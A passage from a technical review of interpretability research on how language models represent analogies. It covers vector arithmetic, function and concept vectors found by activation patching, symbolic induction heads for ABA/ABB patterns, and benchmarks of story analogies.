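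When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent human and model answers, the models' lead disappeared, because it had come mainly from many weak, infrequent human answers. How well an answer fit the parallelogram still predicted which of the two answers people would rate higher, so that result does not depend on models being better at the task.

This supports the parallelogram fairly well as a description of what makes a word analogy good, but less well as a description of how anyone arrives at an answer. Closeness to C still gave the answers of both people and models a better average rank than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues point out that a few very bad misses dominate that average, with 1 percent of the human answers accounting for half of the parallelogram's mean rank.

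The most direct test of what models represent gave evidence against the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement in the hidden states of the four models whose hidden states they could access. Fit to the parallelogram there predicted the ratings with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 in GloVe. The prediction was even weaker when they took the hidden states from the full analogy instead of from isolated words. A model can evidently produce answers that form good parallelograms in GloVe without having clear ones in its own hidden states.

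### Parallelograms inside language models

The result may be weak partly because a hidden state also carries other information, including a word's spelling, length and grammatical form. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to filter out this information in Meta's Llama-2-7b. They started from two groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact form.

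An attention head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix, which preserves some directions of the hidden state and suppresses others. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads and multiplied each word's hidden state by the total. They then tested whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* was nearest to *Beijing*. Accuracy rose from 47 percent with raw hidden states to 80 percent with the transformed ones. For changes of form, such as *code* to *coding*, the matrices of the token heads worked better.

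This is better evidence than the older arithmetic for two reasons. The wrong answers were often words from the question, so those words must have been allowed as answers. The heads also came from a study of copying, so nobody had fitted the matrices to analogies. But the task was easier in one way, because the candidates were only the words used for that relation, not the whole vocabulary.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

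$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, and many of them correspond to recognizable concepts. Li, Michaud and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, for sets of four features that form a parallelogram, and found mostly noise.

To find out why, they examined an early layer's hidden states for word pairs with known relations. The differences between words varied most along a direction that mainly tracked word length. *Austria*, *Vienna*, *Switzerland* and *Bern* should form a parallelogram, but *Switzerland* is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the shape. Some of the other unwanted directions had no clear interpretation.

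Removing these directions made the figures much cleaner. This was done with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps directions in which word differences vary a lot between relations and little within one. The step from *Austria* to *Vienna* then ran parallel to the step from *Switzerland* to *Bern*, but the steps differed in length, so the four words formed a trapezoid. However, linear discriminant analysis requires labels for which pairs share a relation, so some of the improvement comes from the labels. Feucht and colleagues chose their directions without such labels.

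The abstract of *The Geometry of Concepts* describes parallelograms as part of the structure of autoencoder features, but the clean examples come from hidden states. The autoencoder may cause some of the noise among the features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders split continuous geometric arrangements into many small, overlapping features, which makes the geometry hard to see in any one feature.

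None of these experiments tests whether a model uses the steps. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) come closer to testing this in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as capital cities and past tenses. In a variety of these tasks, a key part of the mechanism was adding a vector to the hidden state, usually in the block that processes each position separately. They found this only when the model had to recall the answer from training, not when it could take the answer from the prompt.

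### Function vectors and activation patching

An added vector can also come from whole prompts rather than from the difference between two words. A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples, such as *hot* → *cold* and *big* → *small*, and apply it to a new word. This is called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts. They then added the average to GPT-J, an older open model, while it processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

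To find out which attention heads were responsible, Todd and colleagues used activation patching. The method copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another run, and measures whether the answer changes:

1. Run the model on clean prompts, in which every example is correct, and average the output of each head $a$ at the last token. Call this average $\bar a$.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, in which the answers are shuffled, so that *hot* might come with *small*.
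3. Repeat the corrupted run with that one head's output replaced by $\bar a$, and compare the probabilities of the correct answer $y$.

The difference is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p).$$

If the replacement raises the correct answer's probability on the shuffled prompt from 10 percent to 25 percent, the effect is 0.15. A large effect means the head's output helps restore the information about the task that the shuffling removed.

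Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over many tasks and took the ten heads with the highest averages in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on clean prompts. Adding it about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, averaged over six tasks. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

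The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of *x*, but it did so 67.7 percent of the time with the antonym vector added.

A function vector avoids the problem that opposites pose for the parallelogram. One antonym vector can work for both *possible* and *impossible* because it triggers a computation in later layers, rather than being the offset from one word to the other. Consistent with this, the vector's effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, where little computation remained.

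Hendel, Geva and Globerson reported a similar result in the same year under the name *task vectors*. They took the vector directly from the hidden state, without first selecting heads. They hypothesized that the model first computes a representation of the task from the examples and then applies it to the new word, as summarized in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to appear only at key places in a prompt, such as the colon before an answer. The vectors may therefore form when needed, rather than persist as a record of the examples.

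The experiments are strong evidence that models use the vector, because changing it changes the answer as predicted. It is less clear what the vector represents. Todd and colleagues added a vector to prompts with varied layouts, but this does not show that prompts with very different layouts would produce the same vector.

### Selecting heads by effect or by what they encode

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested exactly this. They used seven relations:

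- antonym (*hot* → *cold*)
- category (*apple* → *fruit*)
- cause and effect (*rain* → *wet*)
- synonym (*big* → *large*)
- translation (*house* → *maison*)
- present to past tense (*run* → *ran*)
- singular to plural (*cat* → *cats*)

Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. All were run through four models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

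The study ranks every attention head in two ways. One ranking uses activation patching, averaged over the set $\mathcal D$ of combinations of relation and format, where $\tilde P_d$ is the set of corrupted prompts for combination $d$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_d}\mathrm{CIE}(a).$$

The other uses representational similarity analysis (RSA). It compares the cosines between a head's outputs for different prompts, $S$, with a table $M$ that has a 1 for every two prompts with the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for all other pairs:

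$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\mathrm{vec}(S),\mathrm{vec}(M)\big).$$

Patching finds attention heads that affect the answer, and adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a function vector. RSA finds heads whose output is similar whenever the relation is the same. Adding up the outputs of the top RSA heads gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a *concept vector*.

In the larger Llama model, function vectors grouped mainly by format. Vectors from the same format were very similar even when the relations differed, with an average cosine of 0.90. But for the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles. Concept vectors grouped by relation across all formats, and more weakly by format.

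The grouping of the concept vectors partly reflects how the researchers chose the heads. The grouping of the function vectors is more informative, because patching does not favour heads that respond to format. Function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for a word instead of a letter, so the request for a letter does not alone explain the grouping.

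The two rankings had few heads in common.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The zero overlaps among the top five heads are evidence against the simpler idea that one small set of heads both holds the abstract relation and produces the answer. They do not show that the two kinds of head overlap less than chance, because the smaller Llama model has 1,024 heads and two random sets of five would almost never overlap. Further down the lists, the overlap is greater than chance. The top 100 heads of each kind in that model share 28, whereas two random sets of that size would share about ten, so the separation is clear at the top of the lists but not complete.

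A head could also get a high RSA score by encoding part of speech rather than a relation, because prompts about plurals contain many nouns and prompts about past tenses contain many verbs. Adding the vectors to a model and observing how it behaves is a partial check.

### The steering test

For this test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Three examples show one relation, such as antonyms, and two show translation from English into French. A new English word follows, and the models tend to translate it. The experiment adds a vector $v$ to the last token's hidden state at one layer, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

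$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

In one prompt, the new word is *salty*. Without intervention, the larger Llama model gives *sa*, the beginning of a French translation, a probability of 49 percent and *sweet* a probability of 2 percent. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
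|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open-ended French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

The function vector from French prompts leads to the tokens *su* and *dou*, which begin French words for "sweet", so it gives an antonym in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly makes the model open a bracket, as it would before choosing an option. All three concept vectors lead to *sweet*.

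The example shows a clearer difference between the two kinds of vector than the results as a whole. Opiełka and colleagues tuned the strength of the vectors on antonym prompts, and the table shows the layer where each vector worked best in its matching format. Across the other relations and models, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these depended less on the format of the prompts the vectors came from.

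The researchers also gave the model prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English, and added a concept vector from English antonym prompts. The vector pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, so that *vivo* ("alive") should lead to *muerto* ("dead"). This makes it unlikely that the vector merely favours English words. It seems to supply the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

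### Why the most abstract heads are not the ones that drive the answer

Concept vectors have very little effect when the prompt contains no examples. They seem only to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can make a model perform a task without any examples.

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether patching picked format-specific heads only because the clean and corrupted prompts had the same format. In the larger Llama model, they copied head outputs from one format into another, for instance from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones, for all six combinations. In each case, the five strongest heads included one to four of the original function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

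The attention heads that encode a relation most abstractly are mostly not the ones that drive performance. When a model answers *salty* with *sweet*, the state that produces the answer may represent "antonym, in an open-ended question". The same model can also contain a more abstract representation of "antonym" that contributes little to the answer. Finding an abstract representation therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it, and the part that drives an answer may not be abstract. This weakens any claim that good performance on analogies must come from abstract representations.

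Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it. Or they might be a backup that normally plays no part. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Patching could also easily miss heads that work only as a group, or that support a relation the model has already picked up. It replaces one head at a time and measures whether this restores performance that shuffling had destroyed, and concept vectors are weak in exactly that situation. A more direct test would be to switch off all the top concept-vector heads on ordinary prompts and check whether accuracy falls.

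### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 papers

The concept vectors first appeared in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025). That paper covered only the two Llama models and three verbal relations: antonym, category and translation. It also compared concept vectors built from three heads each with function vectors built from 20 or 100. The 2026 study adds the Qwen models and four more relations, and uses equal numbers of heads for both kinds of vector.

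Some results also changed. In the 2025 paper, function vectors and concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts both had almost no effect on the mixed task. In the 2026 paper, concept vectors from such prompts did work, as with *salty*. The 2025 paper placed the concept-vector heads in early to middle layers and called them feature detectors, whose output later layers might or might not use. The 2026 paper found concept-vector heads and function-vector heads at similar depths, which fits less well with the simple idea that the model first detects a relation and later acts on it.

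The main conclusion also became more cautious. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues concluded from successful steering that the models use concept vectors. In 2026, with the evidence from patching across formats, they concluded that concept vectors do not appear to drive behaviour in these tasks. The later reading seems right to me as far as the steering evidence goes, because a model may respond to a vector added at ten times its usual strength without depending on it in normal operation.

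Two findings from 2025 have no counterpart in the later study. Concept vectors in the larger Llama model grouped by surface format when the prompt had one example, and by relation when it had two or more. A single pair such as *big* and *small* fits many descriptions, and a second pair narrows them down. This suggests that the abstract state depends on what several examples have in common.

The other finding concerns *previous* and *next*, two relations that the 2026 study leaves out. The larger Llama model correctly answered 98 percent of questions such as *Monday* → *Tuesday*, and 62 percent of those that asked for the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary row of words or letters. Yet no attention head responded similarly to *next* across these tasks. The highest RSA score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. Opiełka and colleagues note that their method could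 have missed a nonlinear representation. Still, the evidence for abstract relations in these models covers relations of meaning and word form, but not a relation that depends only on an item's place in a sequence.

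## How models represent a repeated pattern in a sequence

A sequence can have a structure even when its items mean nothing. *Iac ilege iac* and *ptest yi ptest* share no tokens, but in both the third item repeats the first, a pattern usually called ABA. In *ilege iac iac*, the third item repeats the second, so the pattern is ABB. When experimenters draw the tokens at random, a model can't use what it has learned about particular words to identify the pattern, and has to work it out from the sequence.

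### Why copying what came next is not enough

The best-known mechanism for repetition in language models is the *induction head*. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head predicts the token that followed it the first time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, so after the next "Michael" the head predicts "Jordan" rather than "Jackson".

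An attention head forms a *query* $q_i$ at the current position $i$, and a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including that one. Its output is a weighted sum of the values,

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The match between query and key determines where the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies.

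*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information from each token to the next, so the hidden state at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" includes the information that "Michael" came before it. In a later layer, the query at the second "Michael" matches that information, and the induction head copies "Jordan". One layer is not enough because "Jordan" and the second "Michael" initially have no information in common.

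In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads damages in-context learning. These heads also emerge abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, where the evidence for it is mainly behavioural.

An induction head cannot solve the following prompt, which comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

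```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is *ks*. The last token is a caret, and the tokens that followed earlier carets were *ilege*, *iac*, *yi*, *ptest* and *ixe*, all wrong. Matching the last two tokens doesn't help either, because *ixe* followed by a caret has not occurred before. The third line resembles the first two only in its pattern.

### One prompt in three steps

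Llama 3.1 70B completed 95 percent of such prompts correctly after two examples. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so with three kinds of attention head that act one after another.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second *iac*, the query matches the key of the first *iac*. An ordinary copying head would now copy the token, but the values in these heads are supposed to hold only a token's place within its example. Write $p_1$ for "first item" and $p_2$ for "second item". With invented attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is $0.9\,p_1+0.1\,p_2$. It is the same for *ptest yi ptest*, because the tokens affect the weights but not what the head copies. For an ABB example the output would be $0.1\,p_1+0.9\,p_2$. The third item thus gets the label A in one case and B in the other.
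2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the final caret, they look back to the third item of each finished example, find A both times, and predict A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They look for the token in the unfinished line that goes with A, and copy *ks*.

The last step works only if the model has already attached the label A to *ks*. Yang and colleagues assume this without demonstrating it. They suppose that the model adds a vector for the variable to the token's hidden state, similar to how earlier research found that models track which attribute belongs to which entity.

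### Changing the variable but not the token

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching with paired prompts. The partner of the prompt above is *ilege iac iac*, *yi ptest ptest*, *ixe ks*. It follows the ABB rule, so its answer is also *ks*. The third item of each example is the same token in both prompts.

Suppose a researcher copies a head's output at those third items from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries only tokens, nothing should change. If it carries variables, the variable A is replaced with B and the model should shift towards *ixe*. That answer is wrong for both prompts, so the model cannot get it by copying the other prompt's answer.

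| Heads under test | Source of the copied output | Where it goes | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | ABB prompt, answer *ks* | Third item of each example | *ks* to *ixe* |
| Symbolic induction | ABB prompt, answer *ks* | Final caret | *ks* to *ixe* |
| Retrieval | ABA prompt ending *ixe ks*, answer *ixe* | Final caret | *ks* to *ixe* |

The score for each head is the change in the model's preference between the two answers. If $f(c)[y]$ is the raw score that the model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $c$, and $c^*$ is the prompt after patching, then

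$$s=\big(f(c^*)[\textit{ixe}]-f(c^*)[\textit{ks}]\big)-\big(f(c)[\textit{ixe}]-f(c)[\textit{ks}]\big).$$

All three kinds of head appeared where the hypothesis predicts. A permutation test set the threshold so that the probability of any head in the model exceeding it by chance was less than 5 percent. The largest scores for single heads were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval.

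A score of 1 means that the patch multiplies the odds of *ixe* against *ks* by about 2.7. If *ks* started out 20 times as likely as *ixe*, it would still be about seven times as likely after the patch. Patching a single head therefore shifts the odds in the predicted direction but may not change the model's answer. Patching a whole layer's output at one position had larger effects, with scores of up to about 1.5 for variables and 5 for tokens.

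The attention patterns are also consistent with this. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first item in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. The pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first, so seeing one example seems to help.

Yang and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each part of the heads with two hypotheses, "same variable" and "same token". Each cell gives the correlation with "same variable" first and "same token" second.

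| Heads | Queries | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | see below | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

In symbol abstraction heads, queries depend mostly on tokens and values depend mostly on variables, while retrieval heads have the reverse pattern. A separate test with four-item rules such as ABCB suggested that symbolic induction heads find the right item in earlier examples mainly by its position in the example, not by the variable before it.

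The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about tokens. To check whether they also contain a signal that doesn't depend on the specific tokens, the researchers trained a probe to tell A from B on one set of tokens and tested it on a completely different set. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for symbolic induction heads.

Finally, they switched off heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same result. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, but the test would give the same result for heads that the model needs for everything.

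These results are stronger evidence than any of the work on word pairs, because the model computes the rule from arbitrary tokens, a probe can decode the rule even when the tokens differ, and changing the model's representation of the rule shifts its answer as predicted.

### Other heads, models and tasks

Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads as function-vector heads, since the scores for the two correlated at 0.86. They are different from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, symbolic induction scores and ordinary induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11.

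That overlap suggests a limit on how abstract the mechanism is, because Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors in the same Llama model depend heavily on the prompt's format. A head can respond to a pattern regardless of which tokens fill it and still depend on that format. The main ABA and ABB prompts do not test for this dependence, because they all put carets between items and each example on its own line.

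Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in twelve more models. All nine models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families had nearly perfect accuracy with ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, and they had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

The failure could be due to size or to training data. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is not much smaller than the smallest Gemma model, with about 2 billion. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), even a two-layer model learned abstract templates when trained only on them. The GPT-2 models also had heads that passed the patching tests for the second and third steps, so passing those two tests does not show that a model has the whole mechanism.

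The same three-stage order appeared in Llama 3.1 70B on two other tasks, one using letter-string problems like those Copycat solves, such as changing *i j k* to *i j l*, and the other using synonyms and antonyms. But the model did not always use the same heads. The scores of symbolic induction heads for ABA and ABB correlated at 0.54, while those for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, meaning that heads that mattered more for synonyms tended to matter less for antonyms. This looks more like a common sequence of stages carried out by different heads than a single general mechanism for handling variables.

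### Pattern completion in models and people

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, gave longer patterns to eight open models and 25 people. The people saw a row of eight icons with the last one hidden and chose the missing icon from four options. The models got the same sequences as words. The study used 400 sequences, 50 for each of eight patterns, including ABBAABBA, ABCDDCBA and ABCDEEDC.

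People were right 82 percent of the time. Only the three models with about 70 billion parameters came close:

- Llama 3.3 70B: 82 percent
- Qwen 2.5 72B: 81 percent
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B: 75 percent

The other five, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all scored below 40 percent. The average for all eight was 41 percent, so these five must have averaged about 17 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Three proprietary models from mid-2025 scored between 99 and 100 percent, so this task is no longer hard for the best systems.

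ABCDEEDC was the hardest pattern for both people and models. Across the eight patterns, the accuracy of the Qwen and DeepSeek models correlated with people's at about 0.7. For Llama 3.3, the most accurate open model, the correlation was only 0.27, so a model can be as accurate as people overall but differ in which patterns it gets wrong most often.

Pinier and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether sequences with the same pattern had similar hidden states. This similarity was almost absent in the early layers, peaked at 48 percent of the model's depth on average, and then declined. The same rise and fall occurred in all eight models, including those that did worse than guessing, so some models contained information about the pattern that they could not turn into correct answers. More accurate models tended to have clearer clusters, with a correlation of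 0.71, but this is based on only eight models.

Some of the clustering could come from the number of different words in each sequence rather than the pattern. AAABAAAB contains two different words and ABCDEEDC contains five, so hidden states that encoded only this number would form partial clusters.

The test in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is less open to this objection because each sequence uses exactly two words. The pattern ABBA, for example, appears as *cat dog dog cat* in one vocabulary and as *oil pig pig oil* in another. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where a second probe was less accurate at identifying the words. This again suggests that the model has a state that represents the pattern rather than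 the words.

### The comparison with brain recordings

Pinier and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and tracked eye movements with a camera while people solved the puzzles. They averaged the EEG signal at the front of the head around each moment when a person's gaze settled on an icon. They then made a table of how similar these signals were for each pair of the eight patterns, and compared it with the similarity table from each model's best layer.

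The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 and averaged 0.21, but none was statistically significant. Two other signals, one recorded around the key press and one at rest between puzzles, gave average correlations of −0.05 and −0.09.

Pinier and colleagues emphasize this contrast. In a further test, the correlations for eye fixations were significantly higher than those for the other two signals. However, the test treats the eight models as independent observations, even though all eight correlations use the same human data and the models' tables are very similar. If the human table resembles one model's table by chance, it will resemble the others too.

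The study may have been too small to detect a real match between models and brains. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to correlate, EEG is noisy, and the permutation test can be too strict with such small tables. People also saw pictures while models were given words, which could hide a similarity. Even a significant correlation would have faced the same objection as the clusters, because the number of different icons could affect both where people look and how their brains respond. The study gives good evidence that models group sequences by pattern, but very little evidence that human brains group them the same way.

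### From repeated tokens to plots

The patterns ABA and ABB differ only in which items are the same. Transformers are well equipped to detect this because attention already measures similarity when it matches queries with keys. Relations such as LOSE and FIND are much harder to detect, because a model can't tell that one person lost something and another found it by comparing any two tokens.

Whether two roles belong to the same person can still matter to a plot. A head that compared the loser's name with the finder's could detect part of the difference between Brian's story and Anna's, but the model would first have to identify the loser and the finder. Unlike in the ABA prompts, where every role has a fixed place, a role in a story can appear anywhere, and the text may refer to the same person as "Brian", "he" or "the owner".

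A plot also needs higher-order relations, such as the causal links from Anna's loss to Dan's find and the return. The patterns ABA and ABB have no such relations, so a model could have the whole three-step mechanism and still miss the plot that two stories share.

### Whether to call the mechanism symbolic

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because it has two properties of symbol processing. The first is invariance, meaning that a variable has the same representation whatever fills it. The probe results support this. The second is indirection, meaning that the variable points to content stored elsewhere, as when A leads to *ks*. The attention patterns of the retrieval heads support this property.

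The choice of task somewhat strengthens the claim. Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on similar patterns in 1999, and researchers have cited such results as evidence that human thinking involves symbols. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) showed that a type of transformer can, in principle, run general programs over symbols, but it did not show that such networks learn to do so.

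One objection is that the invariance is incomplete, since the heads' outputs retain some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the model probably implements the three steps only approximately. People's reasoning, like that of models, also depends on content, and in this respect both differ from a computer program that manipulates variables exactly.

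A more serious objection is that the variables may only be positions within a line. In every ABA and ABB example, A is the first item and B is the second, so "predict A" and "copy the first item of this line" give the same answer. The proposed values of the symbol abstraction heads hold this kind of positional information. Pointing to a position is a form of indirection, but a more limited one than a variable that can stand for a role wherever the role occurs. Prompts that put A at different places within the line would help to tell the two apart.

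Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show how a model represents the pattern. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by rotating hidden states instead of using the other two kinds of head.

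"Symbolic" is a fair description if it means that the model computes a label largely independent of the tokens and uses that label to find the answer. The word often also implies a general system that can combine variables into new and nested structures, such as a cause that links two events. The experiments on ABA and ABB don't test for such a system. Symbolic mechanisms are also compatible with statistical approximation, although Yang and colleagues contrast the two, because the model learned its mechanism by predicting text and appears to carry it out only approximately.

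## Whether stories with the same plot look alike inside a model

Researchers can look for a shared plot in a model's hidden states in two ways. They can run each story through the model separately and compare the hidden states, so that any similarity comes from how the model represents a story by default. Or they can put both stories into one prompt, where the model may compute a similarity that is absent when it processes each story alone.

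When a model reads stories separately, its representations of them are similar mainly because the stories share a topic, and the effect of a shared plot is small or hard to detect. The results are better when a model reads both stories together, but shared wording and sentence form could explain part of them.

### Two-sentence stories

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, the text's embedding. To find out what makes two embeddings similar, researchers need story pairs rated separately for surface and structure. *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) contains 24,388 pairs of very short stories, about 20 tokens each. A language model wrote the second story of each pair as an analogy to the first, or wrote both. Crowd workers then rated each pair from 0 to 3 on surface similarity (entities and topics) and on structural similarity (relations).

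In one pair, a stream becomes a river that keeps to its path, and a child becomes an adult who keeps maturing. The pair scored 0.6 for entities and 2.8 for relations, so it is a far analogy. In another pair, both stories describe a broken and confused memory, and the scores were 2.7 and 3.0. To separate such cases, Cheng and colleagues compute

$$\text{analogy score}=\frac{\text{relation similarity}}{1+\text{entity similarity}}.$$

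The river and the child get 2.8/1.6, or 1.75, and the two broken memories get 3.0/3.7, or 0.81.

The table gives the rank correlations between these ratings and the cosine similarity of the two stories' vectors. The last row compares crowd workers with experts.

| Source of the similarity | Entities | Relations | Analogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
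| RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| GloVe vectors of the nouns only | 0.26 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| GloVe vectors of the verbs only | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa after training on these pairs | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Crowd workers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary embeddings suit a search for literal similarity but not for analogies. That seems right, but the embeddings could still capture relations despite the zeros in the last column. Cosine similarity rises with the similarity of both entities and relations, and the analogy score divides one of these by the other, so the two effects can cancel. The correlations of 0.27 and 0.29 with relations may reflect some shared structure, or they may come from entities, if pairs with similar entities also tend to have similar relations.

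### The same characters with different causes

A better design gives both candidate stories the same characters, so that topic can't favour either. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus wrote 18 such problems in 1993. Inani, Kabra and colleagues ran them through BERT, an early Google language model, in their 2025 conference paper *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*.

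In one source story, a teacher wants a raise. The principal raises his own pay and says there is no money for the teachers, so she sets fire to his office. Both candidate analogues are about McGhee, a sailor who wants a few days on land. In the true analogue, the captain announces his own vacation and keeps the crew on board, and McGhee blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the false one, McGhee attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the captain makes his announcement afterwards. Nearly the same events occur in both, but the announcement causes the attack only in the true analogue.

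BERT's embedding of the source was closer to the true analogue than to the false one in 14 of the 18 problems (78 percent). Guessing would do that well about 1.5 percent of the time. People were right 84.7 percent of the time. However, the cos‌ines for the true and false analogues were very close, and the size of the difference was almost uncorrelated with how hard people found each problem (−0.03).

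Similar wording may account for some of this success. The teacher becomes "so angry that she decided to take revenge", and the sailor in the true analogue becomes "so upset that he decided to get revenge". The false analogue has no such sentence. An embedding that captured only wording would therefore tend to favour the true analogue in this problem, and with only 18 problems, a few such cases would noticeably affect the overall score.

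Inani and colleagues also asked newer models to choose between the candidates. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was right 85 percent of the time. The version with 8 billion parameters was right 65 percent of the time, which is worse than a simple cosine comparison using BERT. The problems have been in print for decades, so the larger models may have seen them in training.

### Stories that share a proverb

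A different difficulty with longer stories is deciding when two of them have the same structure. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) counts two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. It draws on 2,500 short stories that crowd workers had written to illustrate 250 proverbs, and uses them to build 1,096 problems, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor.

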